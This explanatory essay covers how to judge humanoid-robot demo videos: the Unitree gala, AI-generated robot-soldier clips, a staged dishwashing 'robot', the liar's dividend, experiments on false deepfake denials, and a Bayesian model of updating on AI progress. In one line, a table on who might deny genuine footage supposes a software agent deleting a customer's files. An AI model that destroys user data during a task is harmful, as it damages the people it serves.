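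Unitree's performance had by far the largest audience. On 16 February 2026 its robots fought with sticks, flipped and did "drunken boxing" beside young martial artists at the Spring Festival Gala, the Chinese state broadcaster's new year show. A year earlier, they had waved handkerchiefs on the same show. An X user claimed to have seen the robots "barely shuffle" at a live demonstration in Shenzhen a month before the 2026 gala, and accused the company of using computer graphics. The Blaze's *China debuts 'scary' martial arts robots capable of backflips and weapons training* (2026) repeated the accusation but found no concrete evidence of faking.

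The accuser reasonably started from what they expected the robots could do, but a robot that shuffles at a trade demonstration may be running different software from one that has rehearsed a routine. According to Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026), Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, said the team had run hundreds of millions of training iterations in simulation before fine-tuning on the physical robots. The robots used a launching platform for the highest jumps, of two to three metres. Eleven days before the gala, China Daily's *Robots take center stage* (2026) reported that six Unitree robots had already performed at a pop concert in Chengdu.

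According to Daily Dot (2026), Unitree published further material on the night and described the performance as fully autonomous, but sceptics remained. Geopolitechs thought the routine was pre-programmed and possibly remote-controlled. Unitree had much to gain from the show. Asia Society's *China 5* called the gala a "super roadshow" for robot firms preparing to sell shares, and Fortune (2026) reported that Unitree's stock rose 460% around its listing that August.

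### Fakes that people believed

The day after the gala, a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili uploaded a clip of about 48 seconds in which humanoid robots fire machine guns in the mountains. It had a disclaimer in red that the scenes were fictional and AI-generated, but copies soon appeared on X without it. One post describing the clip as a "Unitree Robotics robot shooting test" got more than 1.5 million views. Another user wrote that China had deployed more than 10,000 robot soldiers.

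The robots resembled Unitree's G1, a real model, and the gala had just shown the company's machines handling weapons, so people who believed the clip were extrapolating from something true. The gala performance struck one viewer as impossible, but it may have made a synthetic clip seem plausible to others.

Das (2026), in *AI Video Shared As Chinese Robots Being Trained For War*, used a reverse image search to trace the clip to Bilibili two days after the upload. Specialists who examined it for Das noticed that the guns ejected no shell casings, and the detector Hive identified Seedance 2.0 as the probable generator. Steinwehr (2026), in *Fact check*, published three days later, also found that a magazine disappears from a rifle, a robot passes through a stack of sandbags, and the lettering on a robot's chest keeps vanishing.

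Steinwehr also examined a second clip by the same Bilibili user, which showed robots and four-legged machines fighting among ruins. Somebody had added a logo and captions to make it look like a report from a Chinese military television channel, though the logo lacked some characters. The creator had labelled this clip as AI-generated entertainment too, so the intent to deceive evidently came from whoever added the branding. One post of the clip drew more than 680,000 views in less than a day.

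Unitree didn't answer Steinwehr's questions. It sells the G1 as a civilian robot and warns buyers against dangerous modifications. Steinwehr pointed out that none of this rules out armed tests of such robots. Debunking the clip only removes one piece of evidence for them.

In June, Qualia, a small Swedish robotics software company, posted a video of a humanoid entering a kitchen and washing dishes. The caption said Qualia's models make robots work "on the floor, not in a demo". Google DeepMind had recently selected the company for a European robotics programme, which made the clip somewhat more credible. When a user asked what the robot was, the founder, Fabian Kerj, replied, "The humanoid is not a real robot." Kerj added that the company built training infrastructure and that the video had got people's attention, which also shows why the company had an interest in posting it.

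Some viewers had already doubted the clip because the figure moved so naturally. The Polish report *Pokazali "robota" przyszłości. Bardzo szybko musieli się tłumaczyć* (Spider's Web, 2026) noted that the figure wore fabric, which would hinder a robot's cooling and sensors, and concluded that it was a person in costume. Tangermann's *Google DeepMind Partner Posts Video of Fake Humanoid Robot* left open how the company had made the clip.

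If Qualia did film a person, the clip was a staged recording, and neither an accurate AI detector nor a camera's signed record would have exposed it. Movement that seemed too human would then have led viewers to the right answer about Qualia, but it led them to the wrong one about IRON, which also wore a fabric-like covering. Movement and covering alone therefore couldn't distinguish a person in a costume from a robot with a soft shell.

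A generated clip circulated as footage of a race at the Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026. Anika K (2026), in *AI-Generated Video Shared To Show a Race*, reported that video detectors failed on it, probably because it contained no human faces. A still-image detector did rate screenshots of the clip as very likely AI-generated. The false claim spread even though the uploader had said in the comments that the clip was generated, which the uploader confirmed when the fact-checker asked.

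In October 2019, the production company Corridor posted *New Robot Makes Soldiers Obsolete*, a parody in which a robot shoots at targets while its handlers push it around. A man in a suit played the robot, and Corridor replaced his appearance using computer graphics. The company published the technique within days, but Snopes found the clip going viral again as real on 3 May 2023. The explanation was in a separate video, so people who saw a repost didn't see the explanation.

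### Proof that a determined forger could copy

The people behind these fakes were mostly candid, and Corridor, Qualia and both uploaders admitted what they had done. Some of the evidence that settled these disputes would not expose a determined forger, who would leave off the AI label, remove visible errors, prepare supporting material in advance and keep lying when challenged.

Raw footage is the simplest proof for an honest company to supply, but it loses value as forging becomes easier. Suppose that 80% of honest makers release raw footage when accused of faking a clip, and 10% of forgers can produce something equally convincing. The footage then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.10, or 8, and raises a 50% chance that the clip is genuine to 89%. If better tools let 60% of forgers match it, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the chance rises only to 57%. These invented rates illustrate why the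 same kind of video could have settled an argument in 2019 and prove much less now.

Releasing behind-the-scenes video quickly doesn't help much, because a forger can make it in advance. A long continuous take is better evidence. If each ten-second stretch of generated video had an independent 10% chance of showing a visible error, a three-minute take would have only a 15% chance of showing none (0.9¹⁸). The forger could still regenerate the bad stretches and hide the joins, so a long take makes forgery harder but doesn't rule it out.

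A second camera helps test whether footage is genuine because two views of one event must match on where everything is at each moment. AI video generators may not produce consistent views, but computer graphics artists can build one three-dimensional scene and render it from any angle. UBTECH's drone video was therefore weaker evidence against Adcock's accusation than it would have been against a claim that an AI generator made the clip. It also came from the company under suspicion.

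Footage from strangers is much better evidence. When IRON fell in the mall, any shopper could have been filming, and a forger would have had to control or silence all of them. Viewers without special skill can search for other angles of the same event and check that the accounts that posted them have no link to the robot's maker.

People who watch a robot in person can rule out computer graphics but not a costume, which is why IRON's first audience could still doubt what it saw. Viewers at home can be less sure, because a broadcaster can insert graphics or recorded footage into a live programme. For Unitree's gala, the stronger evidence came from the young martial artists who fought the robots with sticks and later talked about it.

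Seeing in person that a robot is real does not establish who developed it either. At an expo in India in February 2026, a professor claimed that a robotic dog on Galgotias University's stall was the university's own work. Das reported that internet users disputed this, the organisers asked the university to leave its pavilion, and the university admitted that it had not developed the robot.

Cutting a robot open is the best way to rule out a person in a suit. But XPeng chose which part of IRON to cut, and a determined forger who planned to cut a leg would hire a performer with a prosthetic one. The machinery in IRON's back and the size of its hands made the theory far-fetched, but XPeng could have refuted it more directly by letting a sceptic choose where to cut. Opening one robot also doesn't verify footage of others, so cutting open one Walker S2 would not have shown that hundreds stood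 behind it.

Tracing the first upload works well when someone has reposted another person's clip, as happened with both robot-soldier videos. It would fail against a forger who posted the original from a new account with no label, though the search may still turn up a clue, such as an account that has posted nothing else or a date before the supposed event. Fact-checkers need the earliest copy, because anyone can repost a genuine clip and label it AI-generated.

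A creator's admission is strong evidence that a clip is fake when it damages the creator, as Kerj's did to some extent. It is stronger when the creator also shows how the fake was made, as Corridor did with before-and-after footage that could hardly have come from anyone else. An unsupported admission from an unknown account is weaker evidence, since people sometimes claim credit for things they didn't make, and someone with a motive could falsely claim to have faked a real recording. The lack of an admission is almost no evidence that a clip is genuine, because a determined forger would admit nothing.

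Sales to customers are harder to fake than video. In a standard disclaimer, the Hong Kong exchange takes no responsibility for the contents of UBTECH's results announcement, so the filing is still the company's own account. But UBTECH would risk prosecution if it invented revenue, and the partners it names, such as Foxconn and BYD, could contradict it. Anyone who buys a T800 can check whether it kicks like the one in the advertisement.

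When a company is determined to deceive, the most reliable evidence comes from people it doesn't control, such as strangers who film the robot, customers, and inspectors who choose what to open. Raw footage, a second camera angle from the company and a written notice shouldn't settle the matter alone, but they are worth asking for because an honest maker can easily supply them and a refusal is mildly suspicious.

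Anonymous fakes are harder to disprove. Suppose somebody had made the robot-soldier clip without a label, fixed the vanishing magazine and posted it from a new account. There would have been no machine to open and no audience to question. The absence of other footage would have proved little, because the supposed exercise would have been secret. Unitree might have denied it, but believers would have expected a denial. Such a clip shouldn't count as evidence until someone identifies where it was filmed.

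## When genuine footage is called fake

Most of the people who doubted XPeng, UBTECH and EngineAI seem to have believed what they wrote. Others call a recording fake although they know it is genuine, because it damages them. The benefit they gain is called the liar's dividend, a term that two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, introduced in an article on deepfakes that first circulated in 2018. They argued that once people know convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can deny it and hope to be believed.

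Falsely claiming that footage is fake can help the person making the claim even if few people believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about evidence at the International Criminal Court, describes a hypothetical commander who appears on video giving an unlawful order and claims that somebody cloned the audio. The judges may reject this, but by then the commander may have delayed the trial, forced an expensive dispute between experts and given supporters a claim to repeat.

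### Lies, honest doubt and general distrust

A viewer who takes XPeng's robot for a person in a suit has made an honest mistake, and seeing the machinery may correct it. A viewer who distrusts recordings in general is more likely to call any genuine clip fake. A liar already knows the footage is genuine, so further evidence can change how many people listen but not what the liar wants them to think.

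*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026), a study of Sudan's civil war, uses the term "perceived deepfake" for genuine footage that members of the public reject because it clashes with their politics. This can happen without anyone lying, but real cases are often mixed, because a politician's lie that the footage is fake gives people a reason to cite for rejecting it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns the liar's dividend into a calculation. Take a recording that has no signed record of its origin and that a detector has passed as genuine. The probability that it really is genuine is

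P(genuine) = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of recordings that are fabricated, c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signed record, f is the detector's false-alarm rate and s is its hit rate. The dividend is one minus this probability. If 10% of recordings are fabricated, the detector catches half of them and wrongly flags a quarter of genuine ones, and no recordings are signed, the dividend is 0.05 / (0.675 + 0.05), or about 7%. It would rise to 27% if 80% of genuine recordings were signed, and to 60% if 95% were. Widespread signing would therefore help a liar who was filmed on a device that doesn't sign. The same source gives a dividend of zero for signed recordings, but "small" would be more accurate, because a Nikon camera has signed an AI-generated image.

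This formula measures how much doubt an unsigned recording deserves before anyone has denied it. A denial is separate evidence, and it is weaker the more often people falsely deny genuine recordings. People in fabricated recordings almost always deny them. If half the people in genuine recordings also deny them, a denial is twice as likely when the recording is fake, and it should raise the 7% to about 13%. If nine in ten do, it should raise the 7% only to about 8%.

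### Denials in court and in politics

The best-known denial that concerned an AI capability came from Tesla's lawyers. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Model X hit a highway barrier in California with Autopilot switched on, and his family sued. Their lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements, including his claim in a 2016 on-stage interview that two of Tesla's cars could already drive autonomously "with greater safety than a person". According to an April 2023 Reuters report, Tesla responded that Musk could not recall the details and that he, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes.

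Tesla said only that fakes of Musk exist, which was true, and did not claim that this interview was one of them. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for their public statements, and she tentatively ordered Musk to testify for up to three hours. The recording was easy to defend as genuine because Musk had spoken in front of a conference audience and the video had been online since 2016, more than a year before the first popular deepfake software appeared. Tesla settled in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury weighed the statement.

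In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol posted a statement that AI had generated a leaked recording of him talking with other political figures. Investigators later found the recording authentic. Mohamed sorted 105 of the most-liked comments under the post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of the statement and two (1.9%) expressed belief in it. Many commenters argued that AI could not have produced the inside jokes, the local slang or the voices talking over each other.

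The denial persuaded few of the commenters, but the sample is weak evidence of what Ardol's own supporters thought, since the most-liked replies under a controversial post often come from opponents. The commenters' reasoning also depended on what voice cloning could do in 2023, so the same argument would be weaker now.

In other cases, an opponent of the person on screen calls the footage fake. In 2019, an allegation that a video of Gabon's president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, *The Liar's Dividend*, 2024). The president was alive and stayed in office until 2023.

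In March 2026, a detector rated a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu at a café as almost certainly AI-generated. The New York Times reported that month that the liar's dividend had become prominent during the war in Iran. Strictly, the term applies only to people who called the video fake while knowing it was genuine. Many of those who shared the detector's score probably believed it.

False accusations also harm people who never appear in the footage. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, describe how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and prosecutors later conceded that they couldn't prove the claim.

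Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, a summary for general readers by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, notes that experts have often failed to reach a firm conclusion in such disputes, for example about whether audio was fake. When that happens, someone who lies by calling a genuine recording fake is never proven wrong.

### Five experiments on whether the denial works

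Schiff and colleagues ran the first experiments on the liar's dividend in five online surveys of 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some watched a subtitled clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript. Most then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement claiming that the story was false or, if they had watched a clip, that the video was a deepfake. Participants rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

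The invented statements came in two versions, matching two proposed ways of gaining the dividend. One appealed to uncertainty by stressing how hard it is to know what is true. Schiff and colleagues modelled it partly on Spain's foreign minister, who responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. Tesla made the same appeal in its argument about Musk. The other version rallied supporters by blaming the politician's opponents, as an American mayor did when he dismissed genuine tapes as an attempt to hijack a public ceremony.

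Two of the surveys tested both text and video, using the same design 21 months apart. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each statement raised support compared with silence.

| Fieldwork | Text, uncertainty | Text, rallying | Video, uncertainty | Video, rallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 (2,503 people) | 0.19 | 0.15 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| November 2022 (4,432 people) | 0.24 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

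Across the four surveys that compared a false claim with silence, the gains after text reports averaged 0.17 for uncertainty and 0.21 for rallying. These gains are modest, though a single short statement produced them. With a gap of 0.2, someone who read the false claim would rate the politician higher than someone who didn't about 56% of the time. In the first survey, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim.

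The two routes were hard to tell apart. Schiff and colleagues expected uncertainty to work best on independents and rallying to work best on the politician's own party. Rallying raised support most within the party (0.28), but it also raised support among the opposing party (0.17), and independents did not respond especially strongly to uncertainty.

It is less clear that the claims worked by changing beliefs. Three surveys found no clear drop in belief in the scandal. In response to a more direct question in the last one, 44% agreed that the politician had "really said" the words when the politician stayed silent, compared with 36% and 35% after the two kinds of false claim. A politician may gain partly by looking combative, or by giving supporters a reason to stay loyal, without persuading them that the story is false.

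The fear of fakes may also matter less than the name "liar's dividend" implies. The October 2021 survey compared a false claim of misinformation with an apology and with a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation. The false claim outperformed the apology by 0.10 but the flat denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be chance. Politicians denied things successfully long before deepfakes, and this experiment doesn't show that blaming misinformation works much better than a flat denial.

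Trust in the media did not fall in any of the surveys that compared the false claims with silence. It was 0.12 lower after a false claim than after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms the reporting was right. Trust was already low, at 23% to 33%, and each participant saw at most two false claims, so hearing such claims for years might still reduce it.

One survey tested whether a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim would help. The fact-check reduced a gain of 0.08 to almost nothing. That is encouraging, but the original gain was barely distinguishable from chance, so the fact-check had little to remove.

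### Whether video still protects against a false denial

The clearest good news in those surveys is that false claims mostly failed against video, but this finding needs three qualifications. The groups were fairly small, with roughly 420 people for each kind of response to a video in 2021 and 715 in 2022, so the surveys could easily have missed a real gain of 0.1. The wording also differed, because a politician facing a transcript said the story was false, while one facing a clip had to make the bolder claim that somebody had made a deepfake. The last fieldwork finished in November 2022, before convincing video generators were available to the public.

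The denial worked against video only in that last round. Between the two rounds, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Greater awareness may have made the denial more believable, but the second round also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalty was stronger, and used a different pool of participants. Schiff and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

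*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) tested video again, with fieldwork in early 2024. The 182 participants, mostly students and recruited through German-language channels, watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech, and read that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then saw an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

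Falsely calling the footage a deepfake earned both politicians higher leadership ratings than apologising did. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one averaged 4.39 after the false claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other averaged 4.07 and 3.01. The overall gap is about one standard deviation, five times the size of the effects that Schiff and colleagues found for text. With a gap that size, someone who read the false claim would rate the politician higher than someone who read the apology about 76% of the time.

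Much of the gap may come from the apology. A politician who admits to being drunk at work removes all doubt, which probably lowers ratings more than silence would. Grohmann and colleagues did not include a group that saw no response, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. Their participants also judged strangers from another country, whereas half the videos in the American surveys were somewhat familiar to viewers. Viewers with little other knowledge should be easier to sway.

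The false claim also made people more suspicious of the footage. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (manipulated), average ratings rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for one video and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other. Even people who had just read the politician's apology were, on average, undecided about whether the first video was real. But suspicion accounted for only about a sixth of the politicians' gain in perceived leadership, which fits the earlier sign that a false claim can help without changing many minds about the evidence. General trust in the media again showed no clear change.

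The 2021 and 2022 results may no longer hold. Viewers in recent tests called between 24% and 42% of genuine clips synthetic without being prompted, so a politician who falsely calls a video a deepfake now starts with a partly convinced audience. But no experiment since convincing generators arrived has shown that falsely calling a video fake works better than saying nothing. To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat the American experiment with current viewers, keep the group in which the politician stays silent, and add one in which the politician accurately denies a real deepfake.

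That last group matters because participants can't know which claims are false. If viewers tend to believe video and ignore denials, an honest person denying a fabricated clip will struggle as much as a liar denying a genuine one. Schiff and colleagues make this point, suggesting that there may be no truth-teller's dividend either.

### What warnings and AI videos do to trust in real ones

People can come to distrust genuine footage even when no one has falsely called it fake. In the MIT experiment by Wolf and colleagues, people who had seen labelled AI videos doubted the human-made ones that followed. They also reported a stronger sense that their perception had been disturbed, and less feeling of social connection, than the control group did.

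With 100 participants, or about 50 per group if the split was even, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Effects that large in a small sample often shrink in replications. The later videos were all human-made, so all the participants' doubts were misplaced, but we can't tell from the result whether they had become worse at telling human-made videos from AI ones or only quicker to say "AI". In a mixed feed, their extra suspicion would also have helped them catch some fakes.

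Ternovski and colleagues included both genuine and deepfake footage in a larger experiment on warnings. In 2020 they filmed an actor as a fictional politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and they made a deepfake of the same speech. Each of 1,396 people saw one version, and half first read a warning above the clip that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. A second experiment gave the same warning to half of 1,925 people before a genuine 2002 clip in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose.

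| Clip | Rise in belief that the clip was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale | The same, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the fictional politician | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Genuine clip of the fictional politician | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Genuine clip of Romney | 0.26 | 0.2 |

The warning made viewers more suspicious of genuine and fake footage alike, and no better at telling them apart. Without it, 24.2% of viewers agreed that the deepfake was a deepfake, and 24.2% said the same of the genuine Romney clip. With it, the figures were 35.4% and 34.6%. The comparison is rough because the clips and audiences differed, but treating these figures as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about zero with or without the warning. The response criterion falls from 0.70 to 0.39, which means viewers still leaned towards "genuine", but less strongly.

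The warning also made viewers 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, although he had, and the clip they had just watched showed it.

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) used explanation instead of a warning. They had Canadians watch short videos on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce either political disinformation or art. The videos made people more inclined to call online news false and no better at telling true items from false ones. The 897 participants judged headlines with pictures, so the result is only indirect evidence about video, but the pattern matches what Ternovski and colleagues found five years earlier.

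These effects are probably weaker outside the laboratory, for three reasons. The warning in the 2020 experiments appeared directly above the clip, and nobody has measured how quickly its influence fades. Most people have now heard about AI video, so another warning should add less than it did then. Warnings also seem to have much less effect on content they aren't attached to, since the spillover from labelled to unlabelled images that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured was a tenth of the largest effect of a warning placed on the clip itself.

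The search for errors that Shi and colleagues described may also lead warned viewers to call genuine footage fake, because genuine footage contains many oddities, including compression blur, strange reflections and awkward movement. A useful warning would therefore need to describe something that genuine clips rarely contain.

### Who gains from calling an AI demo fake

The liar's dividend originally described people such as a politician in a scandal, who wants the public to disbelieve a genuine recording. It doesn't fit most AI demonstrations, because a robotics company that posts a demo wants the public to believe it. The person with a motive to call the footage fake is usually a rival or a committed sceptic, as in the Gabon case and that of Netanyahu's café video. The company itself has a motive when the footage shows a failure or an executive making a promise.

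| Genuine recording | Who might falsely call it fake | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| A robot succeeds at a task | A competitor, an investor betting against the maker, a sceptic with a reputation to protect | Customers and the public discount a real ability |
| A robot falls, or a software agent deletes a customer's files | The maker or its fans | The public overlooks a real weakness |
| An executive promises an ability | The maker's lawyers | Nobody can hold the maker to the promise |

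The Tesla lawsuit belongs in the last row. The middle row deserves the most attention, because a company can dismiss an embarrassing clip from a stranger's phone much more easily than a scandal on live television. It would also be hard to show that the company was lying, because a clip filmed in a shop and uploaded to a social network will usually have lost any signed record, and the company may be the only party that holds the robot's logs.

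A rival's accusation should count for less than a politician's denial. A politician knows what they said, so an honest denial would be strong evidence if viewers could recognise it as honest. Brett Adcock had no such knowledge of UBTECH's warehouse, so his accusation was only as strong as the reasons he gave, which were weak. Nothing suggests that he disbelieved his own claim, but he had a commercial motive for making it. Viewers would find it very hard to tell this kind of honest doubt from a lie, but they only need to ask whether the accuser would have said the same about a genuine clip. If a rival calls every impressive video fake, the accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a viewer's estimate of whether the clip is genuine.

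Nobody has tested how such accusations affect belief in robot footage. The political effect sizes may not transfer, because they measure support for a politician, which depends on party loyalty, and few people have a comparable loyalty to a robot. The warning experiments are a closer match, because a comment under a robot clip saying that AI can fake this now is much like the notice that Ternovski and colleagues put above their clips. That notice had a larger effect on the fictional politician than on Romney, possibly because viewers had less knowledge to check the clip against. Most people also know little about humanoid robots, so the effect could be at the larger end, around half a standard deviation, for a viewer who reads the comment before watching.

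In the American surveys, false claims worked best against written reports. Many people only read about AI demos, such as a robot loading a dishwasher or an agent finishing a programming job. An accusation of fakery might therefore do most of its damage among people who haven't seen the clip, and showing them the original could undo some of it.

Makers can also gain more than publicity from a false accusation. A claim that footage is computer-generated can draw attention away from a better question, such as who was steering EngineAI's T800. If a sceptic calls a staged recording AI-generated, the company can honestly deny it without addressing whether the recording was staged.

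## What a mixed stream of clips should do to beliefs about AI progress

Most people who scroll past a robot clip never find out where it came from. They still form some idea of what robots can do, so they need a way to revise that idea without knowing the clip's origin.

### A model of updating

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that some robot can load a dishwasher unaided. (All the numbers in this model are illustrative.) The viewer then sees a convincing clip of a robot doing it. How much the viewer's belief should change depends on the probability that such a clip would appear if some robot can do the task and the probability that it would appear if none can.

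Suppose that fakes are rare and these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The clip then has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the belief should rise to about 79%:

0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429

0.429 × 9 = 3.86

3.86 / 4.86 = 0.79

Now suppose that anyone can make a convincing clip in minutes, so that one would appear with probability 0.8 even if no robot could do the task. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, and the same clip should raise the belief only to about 33%.

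The earlier base-rate calculation was about whether one particular clip was synthetic, whereas this one is about whether the appearance of a convincing clip is evidence of what robots can do. The second probability therefore has to include staged recordings as well as synthetic ones. Long before video generators existed, a company could produce a convincing clip by using a hidden operator or choosing the best of fifty takes, so 0.1 may always have been too low.

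A verified public demonstration can be stronger evidence than a clip. Suppose outsiders choose the task, watch every attempt and confirm that nobody is controlling the robot remotely. A capable robot might have a 0.6 chance of having passed such a test, since its maker may not have invited anyone yet. A robot that can't do the task might have a 0.03 chance of passing, because a hidden operator could fool the inspectors. The ratio of these probabilities is 20, which raises the belief that the robot is capable from 33% to about 91%. If inspectors were easier to fool and the second probability were 0.2, the belief would rise to only 59%.

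| What the viewer has seen | Belief if fakes are rare | Belief if fakes are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 30% |
| One convincing clip | 79% | 33% |
| Three convincing clips, independent of each other | 99.7% | 38% |
| One convincing clip and a verified demonstration | 99% | 91% |

Even 38% is too high for a real feed. Clips of the same feat tend to appear together, either because a new generator has come out or because people copied a successful clip, and copies add almost no new evidence.

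A lack of outside testing is also evidence. If fakes are easy to make and a company has had plenty of time to let outsiders test its robot but hasn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.97, or 0.41, and the belief should fall from 33% to about 17%.

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry to viewers. He uses Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information to the extent that it changes the probabilities of the things it might be about. Measured as the base-2 logarithm of the new probability over the old one, the information in the dishwasher clip is about 1.4 bits when fakes are rare (log₂ of 0.79 / 0.30) and 0.12 bits when they are cheap to make. People used to trust video partly because faking it took so much time and money, as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes*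 (2019) explained.

Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replied that deepfakes may well make false positives more likely, but that the threat might still be negligible. In the model, the disagreement is about how far fakes raise the probability of a false positive. If they had raised it only from 0.1 to 0.15, the clip would still take the belief to 72%, and Fallis's worry would be small. At 0.8 it is serious. Nobody has measured this probability for robot clips, and it must vary by subject. It is probably high for a humanoid doing housework, which many people want to see and anyone can generate, and low for a dull industrial task that nobody would bother to fake.

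### Three ways to get it wrong

A viewer who learned to trust video before the current generators existed will update as if fakes were still rare. Each convincing clip will multiply their odds that the capability is real by nine, so they will be nearly certain after three clips, when they should be about 38% confident.

An anonymous clip proves almost nothing, but a verified demonstration is strong evidence even on video. A viewer who has been fooled a few times may dismiss both, leaving their belief at 30% when it should be 91%.

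We can compare these two errors using Brier scores. Suppose that fakes are cheap, that robots can do the task in 30% of such cases, and that clips and verified demonstrations appear independently with the probabilities above. Someone who weighs everything correctly, including the absence of evidence, would have an average Brier score of 0.12. Someone who ignores everything and always says 30% would score 0.21. Someone who weighs verified demonstrations correctly but treats clips as if fakes were rare would score 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

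Blanket rejection therefore beats credulity in this model, which may be why it feels sophisticated. How much accuracy it loses depends on how often the impressive claims turn out to be true. Where robots can do the task, a person who always says 30% scores 0.49 and never improves, no matter how many outsiders confirm that the robots can do it.

Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* describes motivated reasoning, in which people take evidence at face value when it supports what they already believe. Suppose an enthusiast gives the dishwasher claim a 70% chance of being true and a doubter gives it 30%. Both see a clip of a robot succeeding and a clip of a robot failing. If the clips deserve equal weight in opposite directions, seeing both should leave each viewer's belief unchanged. But if the enthusiast accepts only the success, with a likelihood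 ratio of 9, and the doubter accepts only the failure, with a ratio of one-ninth, they end up at 95.5% and 4.5%, and the gap between them grows from 40 points to 91.

When judging whether a clip is genuine, it is reasonable to be more suspicious if it shows something unlikely. But the 30% already includes that suspicion, so using it again to dismiss the clip counts it twice. A person who does this every time can never learn that they were wrong.

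*Real Fakes*, a paper on the philosophy of online misinformation, distinguishes three harms of fakes that fit these errors. Fakes can promote false beliefs, suppress true ones, and undermine a person's warrant, roughly the justification that turns a true belief into knowledge. Someone who became sure that XPeng's IRON was a robot purely because the launch clip looked good was right but lacked warrant, because a good fake would have convinced them just as well.

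### The trap in "too good to be true"

Many viewers use a simpler test and ask whether the feat seems too good to be true. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports that water turns solid in the cold. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly" in requiring very strong testimony, because nothing in his hot country had prepared him for this, even though the reports were true.

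Hume added in a note that freezing was not contrary to the prince's experience, because he had never experienced a cold climate. Similarly, never having seen a robot do something is evidence against a clip of it only if the viewer would have seen one do it by now, were it possible. Someone who last paid attention to robotics two years ago may have as little evidence about current robots as the prince had about ice.

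Suppose that two years ago a well-informed person gave a task a 2% chance of being possible, and that in each year since there has been a 20% chance that robots learned to do it. The chance that it is possible now is

1 − 0.98 × 0.8² = 0.37

A viewer who still starts from 2% will reach 29% after a verified demonstration with a likelihood ratio of 20, while one who allowed for two years of progress will reach 92%. Both use the evidence correctly, and their conclusions differ only because the first started from an older estimate.

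The X user who accused Unitree of faking its gala performance made roughly this mistake. It is probably more common with chatbots. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of a growing gap in how well people understand AI's abilities, and Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reported his view that many people base their opinion of AI on one session with ChatGPT's free version. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its best products, with knowledge that stopped in April 2024, although people naturally expect an AI they can talk with to be the smartest one. A clip of the voice mode fumbling an easy question could therefore be genuine and still be weak evidence of what the best systems of the day could do.

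Fake clips that first make people too optimistic can later make them dismiss real progress. RobotShop's *The Viral Illusion* (2026) argues that people who have seen many exaggerated clips of humanoids will find real ones slow and clumsy, and will fail to notice when they become useful. RobotShop sells robots and offers no data, but the argument is plausible.

Asking whether something is too good to be true led some viewers to the right answer about Qualia's dishwashing figure. But this test is only as reliable as the viewer's knowledge of what machines can currently do, and that knowledge may itself come from clips. A viewer who wants to use the test should first look up what outsiders have confirmed in the past few months.

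### What robot footage does to expectations

There is little experimental evidence on what people conclude about a robot's abilities from a video. The strongest claim comes from Jonathan Hurst, a robotics researcher who co-founded the humanoid maker Agility Robotics. He told Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do everything a human dancer can, whereas a robot arm making the same move would merely look "cool". He added that many start-ups exploit this assumption to raise money. His opinion is informed, but he competes with those start-ups, and nobody seems to have tested the claim directly.

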